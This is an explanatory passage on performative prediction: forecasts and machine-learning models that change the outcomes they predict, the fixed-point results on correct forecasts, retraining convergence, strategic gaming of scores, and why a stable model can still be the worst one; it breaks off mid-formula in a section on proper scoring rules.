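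The 1954 papers showed that a correct forecast exists whenever the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value and R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, even if R is not a straight line. This follows from the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ between the outcome and the forecast. The gap is zero or positive at a forecast of 0%, because the outcome cannot be lower than that, and zero or negative at 100%, because the outcome cannot be higher. Since the gap changes continuously, the intermediate value theorem implies that it is zero at some forecast, and that forecast is correct. In the underdog example, the gap is 80 points at 0% and −60 points at 100%, and it reaches zero at 57.1%. For forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the shares of three parties, the same conclusion follows from a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

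Morgenstern was therefore wrong that publication must ruin a forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction were "those of private predictions" (quoted in Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*).

### Several correct forecasts, or none

There may be more than one correct forecast. Suppose that A gets 20% of the vote after any forecast below 40%, and 80% after any forecast above 60%. Between these limits, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds three points to A's share of the vote. Forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% would then all come true. A pollster who knew this could correctly forecast a landslide for either side, so she could not choose between them on accuracy alone. Similarly, predictions that a bank will collapse and that it will survive may both be self-fulfilling. There can be several correct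 forecasts only if R rises faster than the forecast somewhere. If R falls everywhere, as it does with an underdog effect, there is just one correct forecast, however strong the effect.

If R has a jump, there may be no correct forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the machine-learning theory of the subject, gives a minimal example. The forecast is a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. If Holmes could read Moriarty's estimate of the chance that he will go to Dover, he would behave this way, getting off early when the estimate is at least ½ and staying on the train otherwise. If Moriarty starts with an estimate of 1 and keeps changing it to match what Holmes last did, he will estimate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and be wrong every time. The least bad estimate is ½, which is still wrong because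 Holmes then gets off early.

Votes come in whole numbers, so every real R has jumps. In a large election, the theorem still holds approximately. If no jump is bigger than a tenth of a percentage point, some forecast will be right to within a tenth of a point. Large jumps are a bigger problem, and they occur when many people react at the same threshold or when an official has a rule for acting on the forecast.

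Uncertainty can also prevent a correct forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### What the forecaster has to know

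The theorem proves that a correct forecast exists but does not show how to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster would need to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so might never discover the right number. In the underdog example, if only half of the voters who might react to the forecast believe it, R is 70 − 0.2·ŷ and the correct forecast is 58.3%. A pollster who assumes that they all believe it will publish 57.1%, and A will get 58.6%. The pollster's error is 1.4 points, slightly smaller than the 2-point error from publishing the private prediction of 60%.

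A real pollster may not know whether R slopes up or down. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published research differs on how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are.

Imperfect public forecasts can also do lasting damage. In a 1964 paper by Rothschild on farm prices, described by Palacio-Vera, they would keep the price from ever reaching equilibrium. Perfect forecasts would make the price swing less and less until it settled, provided that the market was stable to begin with.

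Palacio-Vera is more optimistic about cases in which people learn. In his own model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after a wrong forecast. If enough people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how widely people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can be correct even when a correct private one is impossible, because the announcement coordinates them. The forecaster's main difficulty is therefore getting the private prediction right when people are hermits and being believed when they are trackers.

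### From one forecast to many predictions

A pollster publishes one number about a whole electorate, but a video platform makes a separate prediction for each viewer, and each prediction can affect what that viewer does. For the platform, R would have to describe how a whole population responds to an entire model. Perdomo and colleagues replaced R with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that arise once the model with parameters θ is in use. The parameters are the numbers an engineer adjusts when fitting the model.

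Perdomo and colleagues explain the idea with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to predicting who will watch a video. Half of the platform's users are fans of the singer in the video. The model predicts that a fan will watch with probability ½ + θ and anyone else with probability ½ − θ. Before the platform uses any predictions, 70% of fans and 30% of the others watch, so the best fit is θ = 0.2. The platform then shows the video more prominently to people it predicts will watch and less prominently to the rest, which widens the difference between the groups. With θ in use, fans watch with probability 0.7 + 0.2·θ and the others with probability 0.3 − 0.2·θ. At θ = 0.2, these probabilities are 74% and 26%, so the model's predictions of 70% and 30% are already slightly wrong.

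The sensitivity of the distribution map, ε, is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. To measure the shift, Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance (W), which treats two sets of data as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. A map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters. In the video example ε is 0.2. If the platform raises θ by 0.1, on average 2 viewers in every 100 change what they do. If ε is 0, the predictions have no effect on the data, which is what the standard theory of machine learning assumes.

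A performatively stable point is a model that is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss, or error, of model θ on data D. Then θ* is performatively stable if

Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every available model θ

The data on both sides come from the use of θ*. In the video example, the best fit to the data produced under θ is 0.2 + 0.2·θ, which equals θ at the stable point, 0.25. The model then predicts that 75% of fans and 25% of the others will watch, and those proportions do watch. An engineer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use and refitting it to see whether any other model fits better.

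Perdomo and colleagues proved that at least one performatively stable point exists if three conditions hold:

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive for some ε. This rules out jumps like the one in the Holmes example.
- The parameters have to stay within a bounded range that includes its own limits. Without limits, a model might chase an outcome that is always one unit higher than its prediction, and never catch it.
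- The loss is continuous, and it is convex in the parameters, so that its graph is shaped like a bowl. If the graph had two separate dips, a small change in the data could make the best fit leap from one dip to the other, which would bring the jumps back.

The value of ε does not affect whether a stable point exists, but it does affect whether repeated retraining will reach one. The convexity condition is more restrictive in practice because the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a stable point for most large modern models, although they may still have one.

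Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list three differences from the economists' setting. First, the economists looked for a forecast that exactly matched the outcome, but a model may be too simple to predict perfectly even when nobody reacts to it. A stable model is therefore only the best available model for the data that its use produces. A different model, if used instead, might have a lower error on the data that resulted. Second, the economists let the forecast change only the outcome, whereas in machine learning it can also change the features, the facts that the model uses to make its predictions. An applicant who games a credit score changes her features but may be no more likely to repay. Third, a central forecast about the economy affects everyone at once, while a model makes many individual predictions, whose combined effects change the data.

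The distribution map is also a simplification, because it always gives the same data for the same model. In Colombia, families and officials learned over several years how to get a low poverty score, so the same formula produced different data in 1995 and 2003. Researchers have since extended the theory to cases where the data also depend on what happened earlier.

### Accuracy without continuity

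Thresholds are common where officials act on predictions, and they produce the jumps that the existence theorem excludes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors, who often pay extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed threshold. Suppose a group of similar students have a 60% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it, and counsellors help anyone whose prediction is below 70%. Any prediction below 70% leads to help and an 80% chance of graduating, while any prediction of 70% or more leads to no help and a 60% chance, so no single prediction is right for these students.

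Perdomo shows that a forecaster can still achieve a weaker kind of accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the students given a prediction of 70% go on to graduate. Multicalibration requires this within various groups of students as well as overall. More precisely, let p be a student's prediction, x the student's features, and y the outcome, which is 1 for a student who graduates and 0 for one who doesn't. The forecaster chooses a collection of tests, c(x, p), and for each test the average of

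c(x, p) · (y − p)

must be close to zero. A test that always equals 1 checks only that the average prediction matches the average outcome, which is the condition from 1954. A test that equals 1 for girls and 0 for boys checks the same for girls alone.

The school can solve this by choosing each prediction at random. Half of the students get a prediction of 70% and no help, and 60% of them graduate. The other half get a prediction of 69.9% and help, and 80% of them graduate. Overall, 70% graduate, almost exactly as predicted. But the predictions count as accurate only because the tests treat 70% and 69.9% as nearly the same. A test that separated them would show that one was about 10 points too high and the other about 10 points too low. The algorithm that Perdomo uses guarantees accuracy only on tests that change gradually as the prediction changes.

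That algorithm, K29, which Vovk and colleagues devised in 2005, makes one prediction at a time and sees the outcome before making the next. For each value it might predict, it adds up its past errors (outcome minus prediction), giving more weight to cases and predictions that resemble the present one. A positive total means that similar predictions have been too low. If the total is positive at a prediction of 1, the algorithm predicts 1. If the total is negative at 0, it predicts 0. Otherwise, the total changes sign between 0 and 1, and the algorithm predicts a value at which it is zero. The intermediate value theorem guarantees that such a value exists, as it did in the 1954 argument. Here the theorem applies to the algorithm's total, which its designer can make continuous, so the public's response doesn't have to be continuous.

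K29 keeps its average error small even if an opponent sees each prediction before choosing the outcome, so it also works when students and counsellors merely react to predictions. After n cases, Perdomo uses a method called online-to-batch conversion to build a single forecaster from the record. For each new person, this forecaster picks one of the n earlier prediction rules at random. The errors on the tests shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many cases.

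The result requires outcomes to lie within a bounded range. It also assumes that predictions can change outcomes but not features, so it does not cover gaming. The procedure may also be slow to use in a school, because it needs each outcome before it makes the next prediction, and students take years to graduate.

Perdomo himself argues that such predictions are often undesirable. For yes-or-no outcomes, with squared error as the loss and a suitable collection of tests, he proves that a multicalibrated forecaster is also performatively stable, meaning that data collected while it is in use will give no reason to replace it. Yet it can have the worst error of any available forecaster. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point higher than the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise. A forecaster who mixes predictions of 50% with predictions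 barely above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is about 0.25, the same as for calling a coin toss 50-50. A forecaster who always predicts 0% lowers the event's probability to 1% and the error to 0.01. Perdomo does not estimate how common such cases are.

The school has a milder form of the problem. The random predictions are calibrated only because half of the students get no help, and 70% of all students graduate. If every student were given a prediction of 69.9% instead, all of them would get help and 80% would graduate. That prediction would be about 10 points too pessimistic, but the average squared error would fall from 0.21 to 0.17.

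Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to lower the error by changing outcomes instead of by knowing people better. But low error doesn't determine which way the outcomes change. In his example, predictions of 100% and 0% have the same error. If the event is graduating from school, the first leads 99% of students to graduate and the second leads 1%.

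## When does repeated retraining settle at a stable point?

A performatively stable model produces data that give an engineer no reason to replace it. But engineers rarely start with such a model, and they cannot calculate it without knowing the distribution map. What they usually do is retrain: they put a model into use, collect the data that result, fit a new model to those data, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues analysed an idealised form of this, called repeated risk minimisation, in which every round supplies unlimited data and the fit is perfect. If θₜ is the model in use in round t, then

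θₜ₊₁ = the model θ with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

On the video platform, the best fit to the data produced under θ was 0.2 + 0.2·θ. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. Each round reduces the distance to the stable point, 0.25, to a fifth of what it was.

When a prediction undermines itself, repeated retraining approaches the stable point by landing alternately above and below it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a service that predicts travel times in rain and sunshine. If the service predicts a slow trip, fewer people drive and the road clears. Suppose that rain adds 12 minutes when nobody publishes a forecast, and that each minute of predicted delay reduces the real delay by half a minute. Successive refits then predict delays of 12, 6, 9, 7.5 and 8.25 minutes, converging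 on 8.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable point from any starting model if the feedback is weak enough for the loss in question. Three numbers decide whether it is:

- γ measures strong convexity. The loss, plotted against the parameters, must be a bowl with no flat stretches, whose slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom. If γ is high, the data pin the best model down firmly.
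- β measures smoothness. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β. If β is low, a small change in somebody's record cannot pull the model far.
- ε, as before, is the sensitivity of the distribution map.

If ε is below γ/β, exactly one stable point θ* exists, and after t rounds

‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With a factor of 0.5, seven rounds are enough to remove 99% of the original distance, and with a factor of 0.9, 44 rounds are enough. For squared error, β equals γ if only the outcomes respond to the model, so the factor on the video platform is ε, or 0.2.

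Suppose two platforms have identical users but different models, θ and φ. Refitting gives them new models, G(θ) and G(φ). The theorem's proof bounds the distance between the new models in three steps.

1. The data on the two platforms differ, on average, by at most ε·‖θ − φ‖.
2. G(φ) lies at the bottom of the bowl for its own platform's data, where the slope is zero. On the other platform's data, the slope at the same point can be at most β times the difference in the data, or εβ·‖θ − φ‖.
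3. The other platform's bowl has its bottom at G(θ), and its slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance. A slope of at most εβ·‖θ − φ‖ therefore puts G(φ) within (εβ/γ)·‖θ − φ‖ of G(θ).

If εβ/γ is less than 1, refitting always brings the two models closer together, which makes it a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any start. If φ is the stable point, which refitting leaves unchanged, each refit multiplies the other model's distance from φ by at most εβ/γ.

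### How retraining fails

A stable point can exist without strong convexity, but retraining may never find it. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, θ can be anything from −1 to 1, the outcome y is ε·θ, and the loss is proportional to y·θ. For any nonzero outcome, this loss is a sloping straight line, so the best fit is always at one end of the range. If the first model is 0.1, the outcome is slightly positive and the best fit is −1. The outcome then becomes negative and the best fit is 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever. It never reaches the stable point at 0, however small ε is, because a smaller ε makes the line flatter without moving its lowest point.

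Penalising large parameters can help retraining settle. If the loss is y·θ + ½γθ², each round of retraining replaces θ with −(ε/γ)·θ, so θ shrinks towards 0 whenever ε is less than γ. The loss must also be smooth to guarantee that retraining settles. Perdomo and colleagues constructed a loss with a kink that makes the model oscillate for any positive ε.

The third cause of failure is strong feedback. Suppose the loss is squared error and the outcome is always 1 + ε·θ, so that γ/β is 1, and the model starts at 0. At ε = 0.5, the model goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2. At ε = 1, it goes to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there is no stable point. At ε = 2, there is a stable point at −1, but retraining moves the model away from it, to 1, 3, 7 and 15.

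These examples show that no better guarantee is possible from γ, β and ε alone. Retraining may still settle at a stable point when ε exceeds γ/β, because the theorem has to cover the worst problem with the given γ, β and ε, and a particular problem may be easier.

### Retraining the weight on a score

Frankel and Kartik's model of a score that people can game is a useful test case, because the effect of each refit can be calculated exactly. The figures that follow are fresh calculations from the model, not measurements of a real test. A college predicts applicants' natural levels from their scores and refits its decision weight, w, every year. Assume that it eventually learns the natural level of everyone who applied, which is generous, since a real college learns little about the people it rejects. If quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best straight line through the data produced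 under w has a slope of Cov(score, q) / Var(score), so

new w = 1 / (1 + k·w²)

This is the formula for the score's informativeness, where k again measures the spread of gaming relative to the spread of quality. Inflation that everyone shares changes the constant in the fitted line but not the weight.

| Year | Weight if k = 1 | Weight if k = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
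| 2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Long run | 0.682 | alternates between 0.87 and 0.13 |
| Stable point | 0.682 | 0.404 |

Whether the weight settles depends on the slope of the refitting rule at the stable point. Differentiating the rule gives −2kw / (1 + kw²)². At the stable point 1/(1 + kw²) equals w, so the slope is −2kw³. Rearranging w·(1 + kw²) = 1 gives kw³ = 1 − w, and therefore

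slope = −2·(1 − w)

For k = 1 the slope is −0.64. Close to the stable point, each refit overshoots it but lands about 36% nearer. As k rises, the stable weight falls and the overshoot grows. At k = 4 the stable weight is ½ and the slope is −1. For any higher k, retraining moves the weight away from the stable point, and it ends up alternating between two values that add to 1 and multiply to 1/k. For k = 9, these are 0.87 and 0.13.

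When the college gives the score a weight of 0.87, applicants game it so heavily that it explains only 13% of the variation in quality. The college refits to that year's data and cuts the weight to 0.13. Applicants then have little reason to game the score, so it explains 87% of the variation, and the next refit raises the weight back to 0.87. Each refit fits the previous year's data but predicts the next year's poorly, because applicants respond to the new weight.

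A k of 4 is a lot of gaming, because at full weight gaming adds twice as much spread (in standard deviations) to the scores as quality does. But k is higher for a shortlist of similar applicants, so a weight that would settle for the whole pool could oscillate for the shortlist.

The oscillation stops if the college moves only halfway to the refitted weight each year. With k = 9, the weight then goes from 1 to 0.55, 0.41 and 0.40, and stays there. Smaller steps help because the oscillation comes from overshooting. They would not help the runaway model whose outcome is 1 + 2·θ, because each refit moves that model in the wrong direction and a half step would too. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved a general version of this for gradient descent, in which each round moves the model a small step down the slope of the loss instead of refitting it completely. With a suitable step size, gradient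 descent converges whenever ε is below γ/β, but at or above that limit, for some problems no choice of step sizes makes it converge.

### Strategic classification and the credit simulation

Computer scientists call the general version of the college's problem strategic classification. Perdomo and colleagues pointed out that it is one kind of distribution map, which builds the data in three steps. It takes a person with features x and outcome y from the population as it was before anyone responded. The person then chooses the new features, x′, that maximise

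u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x)

where u is what the person gains from having features x′ under model θ, and c is the cost of changing x into x′. The data record x′ together with the original y.

To test retraining on such a map, Perdomo and colleagues built a simulated bank. They took records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. People could change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had. Each person wanted a low predicted risk and paid a cost that grew with the square of the change. The best response is then

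x′ = x − ε·θ

for those three features, so people reduce whatever the model counts against them, in proportion to its weight.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was too large. With only two features, the failure was visible as an oscillation. The theorem's guarantee was very conservative. The penalty in the loss made γ about 0.05, and β was at least 2, so the guarantee could hold only for ε below about 0.03. Of the values that Perdomo and colleagues tried, only 0.01 qualified. For a feature with a weight of 0.1, that ε means a shift of a thousandth of a standard deviation, which is almost no gaming. In the same simulator, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the stable point by retraining until the model stopped changing, and used it to study convergence at ε = 100, thousands of times the limit.

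This simulation used data on real borrowers but assumed that they all responded according to the same rule. Their features therefore all shifted by the same amount, and nobody was better at gaming than anyone else. The simulation is evidence about whether retraining settles when gaming is uniform, but it leaves out the unequal gaming that causes most of the harm in Frankel and Kartik's model.

Better evidence is hard to get. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) know of no study that has built a distribution map by deploying one model after another in the real world and recording how people responded. Doing so would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and the map would cover only the models tried. Most experiments instead add an invented response to a real dataset, as the credit simulation did.

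### How often to put a new model into use

Repeated risk minimisation assumes unlimited data in each round. In practice, data arrive gradually, and an engineer has to decide whether to release each small improvement or save several up. A model changes people's behaviour, and therefore the data, only once it is released. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared "greedy" deployment, which releases a new model after every data point, with "lazy" deployment, which waits for a growing number of data points between releases.

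Both methods converge if ε is below γ/β. With greedy deployment, the average squared distance to the stable point falls in proportion to 1/t, as it does in ordinary learning without feedback. But feedback reduces the effective curvature of the loss from γ to γ − εβ. If εβ is 90% of γ, only a tenth of the curvature remains, and convergence is slow.

Lazy deployment reduces the number of releases needed by collecting more data before each one. Suppose that the number of data points collected before each release grows with the square of the number of releases so far. According to the theory's upper bounds, making the squared distance to the stable point 100 times smaller then takes roughly 10 times as many releases and 1,000 times as much data. Greedy deployment would take about 100 times as many releases and 100 times as much data. A company with plenty of data might well prefer the lazy schedule,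 especially if every release forces its users to adapt again.

In simulations, greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. On the credit data, greedy deployment did better at ε = 0.001, while lazy deployment did far better at ε = 100 and improved further with longer waits between releases. This fits the theory, since under strong feedback an engineer who releases every small update keeps changing the data before learning what the last change did.

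### When some people do not respond

The borrowers in the credit simulation wanted the lowest predicted risk they could get. Many real decisions use a cutoff instead, and a person who knows the cutoff gains nothing by falling just short of it or going past it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, showed that stable points can disappear under a cutoff if even a tiny share of people, chosen at random, do not respond strategically.

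For example, a hypothetical lender would make money on borrowers whose natural scores, before any gaming, are above 600 and lose money on those below. Borrowers can add up to 40 points to their scores, and do so only if that gets them the loan. If the cutoff is 630 and everyone responds to it, borrowers with natural scores from 590 to 629 all score exactly 630. As a group they are worth lending to, because their average natural score is about 610. Nobody now scores between 590 and 629, so the lender has no reason to change the cutoff, and 630 is stable.

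If 1% of borrowers ignore the cutoff, no cutoff is stable. When the cutoff is 630, some of these borrowers have scores of 600 to 629, and the lender is turning away good customers. The same happens at any cutoff above 600, so retraining always lowers it. When the cutoff is 600 or less, the borrowers who bunch at it all have natural levels below 600. The lender would do better with a cutoff just above the bunch, so retraining raises it.

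The lender would lose very little by staying at 630, since it would turn away only a few good customers. The danger is that automatic retraining would lower the cutoff to 600 for the sake of that 1%. The other 99% would then bunch at 600, and those who bunch there are bad risks.

The convergence theorem does not cover this case, because counting right and wrong decisions at a hard cutoff does not give a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Jagadeesan and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that people know the rule exactly and respond perfectly. That assumption implies a spike of people at the cutoff and a gap below it, but the data they cite show neither. American credit scores in 2003 showed no break at 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates, although lenders also used other information and other cutoffs. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant break at the points where the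 site rounds to the next half-star. Scores on New York's high-school exit exams did bunch at the pass mark, but only until reforms around 2012 largely stopped teachers from adjusting marks. Colombia's poverty scores and England's ambulance times also bunched at a limit, but the people recording them could write down the number they wanted, while students and borrowers have much less control over their scores.

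Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore proposed a "noisy response" model, in which each person reacts to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Some aim for 625 and others for 638, so the spike spreads out and a small change in the cutoff produces only a small change in the data. They proved that stable points then exist even if some people don't respond at all. As the noise shrinks to zero, the model approaches the standard one.

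Retraining may not reach a stable point even when one exists, but noise can help with this too. Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, study a college with a fixed number of places and a fixed formula for scoring applicants. Applicants respond to last year's admission threshold, and their responses determine this year's, so the threshold may swing from year to year. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, applicants differ in both their natural levels and their ability to change their scores. They also cannot fully control their results, since extra study does not guarantee a particular mark. Sahoo and Wager show that with enough of this noise, and under some other conditions, there is a single equilibrium threshold and the yearly adjustment leads to it. With a finite number of applicants, the threshold keeps fluctuating a little, but the fluctuations shrink as the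 number of applicants grows.

### Memory, rivals and larger models

Brown and colleagues allowed for gradual adaptation by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, which makes the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe stability in this setting as the point where people have finished adapting to the model and the model is the best fit to the data they now produce. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges under a broader version of the sensitivity condition. In one simple case, a fixed share of people stay as they were each round and the rest respond to the new model. Slow adaptation of this kind can steady retraining. In the college example with k = 9, if half of the applicants adjusted each year, the swings near the stable point would die out much as they do when the college moves its weight only halfway.

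Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list further extensions, most of which follow the pattern of the original theorem. Narang and colleagues proved that several companies whose models affect the same population, such as rival lenders, can all retrain at once and still reach a stable point under suitable conditions on the loss. Mandal and colleagues proved a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and error, when the policy in use changes how the environment behaves. Góis and colleagues modeled people who lose trust in a predictor that has been wrong, which weakens its influence. Bertrand and colleagues found that retraining generative models partly on their own output converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

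With neural networks, it is harder to show that retraining settles at a stable point, because their loss is generally not convex, or bowl-shaped, in the parameters. Mofakhami and colleagues assume that people respond only to a model's predictions. In the original framework, two networks that made identical predictions could still provoke different responses if their parameters differed. The new assumption is more realistic, since few borrowers see a bank's parameters. It also suggests a way around the convexity problem, because squared error is convex in the predictions even when it is not convex in the parameters.

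Even when retraining needs only a few rounds to settle, it can take years, because each round has to wait for people to respond. Drivers may adjust to a new navigation model within hours, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that loan applicants can take years to learn how a new model works, and a bank may have to wait years more to see who defaults. If each round halves the distance to the stable point, seven rounds remove 99% of it, but at two years a round they would take 14 years. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for a company that has to rely on data from real use and cannot simulate the response.

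## Is a stable point a good one?

A stable model is the best fit to its own data, but another model might have produced data that were easier to predict. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest error of all when each model faces the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues define it as the θ that minimises the performative risk,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model θ* is stable if no available model has a lower risk on D(θ*), the data that result from deploying θ*. Performative risk measures each model on the data that result from deploying that model. By definition, no stable point can have a lower performative risk than the optimum.

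### The video platform's best model

The video platform's model predicts a probability of ½ + θ for fans of the singer and ½ − θ for everyone else. In the biased-coin version, the true probabilities are ½ plus or minus (μ + εθ), where μ is the difference that exists without any predictions. On the platform, μ and ε are both 0.2.

The average squared error has two parts. If an event has probability p, even a forecaster who knows p has an average squared error of p·(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. A forecaster who gets p wrong adds the square of the mistake. Therefore

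PR(θ) = [¼ − (μ + εθ)²] + (μ + εθ − θ)² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)·θ²

For ε below ½, this is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The stable point is μ/(1 − ε), where the mistake is zero.

| | Stable point | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Fans predicted to watch | 75% | 83.3% |
| Fans who do watch | 75% | 76.7% |
| Error that remains if p is known | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Added error from getting p wrong | 0 | 0.0044 |
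| Total error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The stable model is calibrated, while the optimal one overstates how many fans will watch and understates how many others will. The optimal model still has lower error, because its exaggerated predictions push the share who watch further from 50% in both groups, which makes their behaviour easier to predict.

Retraining would undo this advantage. Suppose an engineer puts the optimum into use and refits the model to the resulting data. The refitted model, with θ = 0.267, has an error of 0.179 on those data, lower than the optimum's 0.183. But once the refitted model is in use, fewer fans watch and its error rises to 0.186.

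The difference between the two models is small here, but it grows as the feedback gets stronger. At ε = 0.3 the optimum predicts that every fan will watch, although only 85% do. Its error is 0.150, compared with 0.168 at the stable point.

### When the stable point is the worst model

Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart a stable point and an optimum can be:

distance ≤ 2Lε/γ

As before, γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. On the video platform, a move of one unit turns someone who watches into someone who doesn't, which changes the squared error by at most 1, so L is 1. With γ = 2 and ε = 0.2, the limit is 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083.

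Let d be the distance between the stable model and the optimum. The stable model has the lowest error on its own data, so the optimum's error on that data is higher by at least ½γd². Putting the optimum into use shifts the data by at most εd, which lowers its error by at most Lεd. Once in use, the optimum must have an error no higher than the stable model's, so Lεd must be at least ½γd². This gives the limit: d is at most 2Lε/γ.

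The limit is sometimes too wide to exclude anything. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed problems in which the only stable point is the worst model available. A change to the video platform produces one. Suppose the model divides users by whether they joined in an even or an odd month, which has nothing to do with their taste in music. If the platform treated everyone alike, half of each group would watch, so μ is 0. But its recommendations now have a very strong effect on what users watch, with ε = 0.75.

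If θ starts at 0.4, the model predicts that 90% of the even-month group and 10% of the odd-month group will watch, but 80% and 20% do. Refitting corrects the exaggeration by lowering θ to 0.3, then to 0.225, and eventually to 0. Meanwhile the error in use rises from 0.17 to 0.205, then to 0.225, and eventually to 0.25. The stable model gives everyone a 50% chance, and every other model would have a lower error. The best model would predict that everyone in the even-month group and nobody in the odd-month group will watch. Then 87.5% and 12.5% would watch, and the error would be 0.125.

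In Miller and colleagues' construction, the stable point is the worst available model whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where β is the smoothness of the loss. On the platform, that range runs from 0.5 to 1. The convergence theorem guarantees that retraining settles whenever ε is below γ/β, so in this range it reliably leads to the worst model. The distance limit doesn't rule this out, because at ε = 0.75 it allows a distance of 0.75, and every available model is within 0.5 of the stable point.

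### Why the data look reassuring

An engineer checking the model at this stable point would find nothing wrong. In the platform's records, half of each group watched. On those records, a model predicting that everyone in one group and no one in the other will watch has an error of 0.5, twice that of the current model. The engineer would reject it, even though its error would be 0.125 if the platform used it. Collecting more records would not help, because everyone in them would have received the same prediction.

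Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears agreement from the people nearby and learns nothing about what anyone else would say. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an engineer can confirm that a model is stable from that model's own data. To confirm that it is optimal, the engineer has to know how well every other model would do on the data that would result from using that other model.

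### Learning and steering

A model that changes its data can reach a low error in two ways. Let φ be the model now in use and θ its replacement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the replacement's error as

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the brackets is the new model's error on the existing data, which learning reduces by finding patterns already in that data. The term in brackets is the effect of steering, the change in error that comes from changing the people or the outcomes. The equation holds for any numbers, but it separates the effects of learning and steering, which a single error figure combines.

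| Change of model | Old error | New model on old data | Effect of steering | New error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans and others, θ from 0 to 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.210 | −0.016 | 0.194 |
| Fans and others, θ from 0.25 to 0.333 | 0.188 | 0.194 | −0.011 | 0.183 |
| Even and odd months, θ from 0 to 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | −0.375 | 0.125 |

In the top row, most of the improvement comes from the platform learning that fans like the singer. In the bottom row, the platform had nothing to learn, but the error still halved. Someone who saw only the final column would conclude that the platform understood its users best when it sorted them by month. A low error is therefore no evidence of knowledge if the forecaster can influence the outcome. How much a firm can gain this way depends on its influence over the people it predicts, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call its performative power.

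Paying a forecaster for accuracy creates the same temptation. Economists and statisticians use strictly proper scoring rules, under which an honest forecast earns the highest expected score, provided that the forecast has no effect on the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, removed that proviso. In one of their examples a newspaper forecasts the probability, p, of a run on a bank, and its readers react. The probability of a run is then

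p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)·(p − 0.6)·(p − 0.9)

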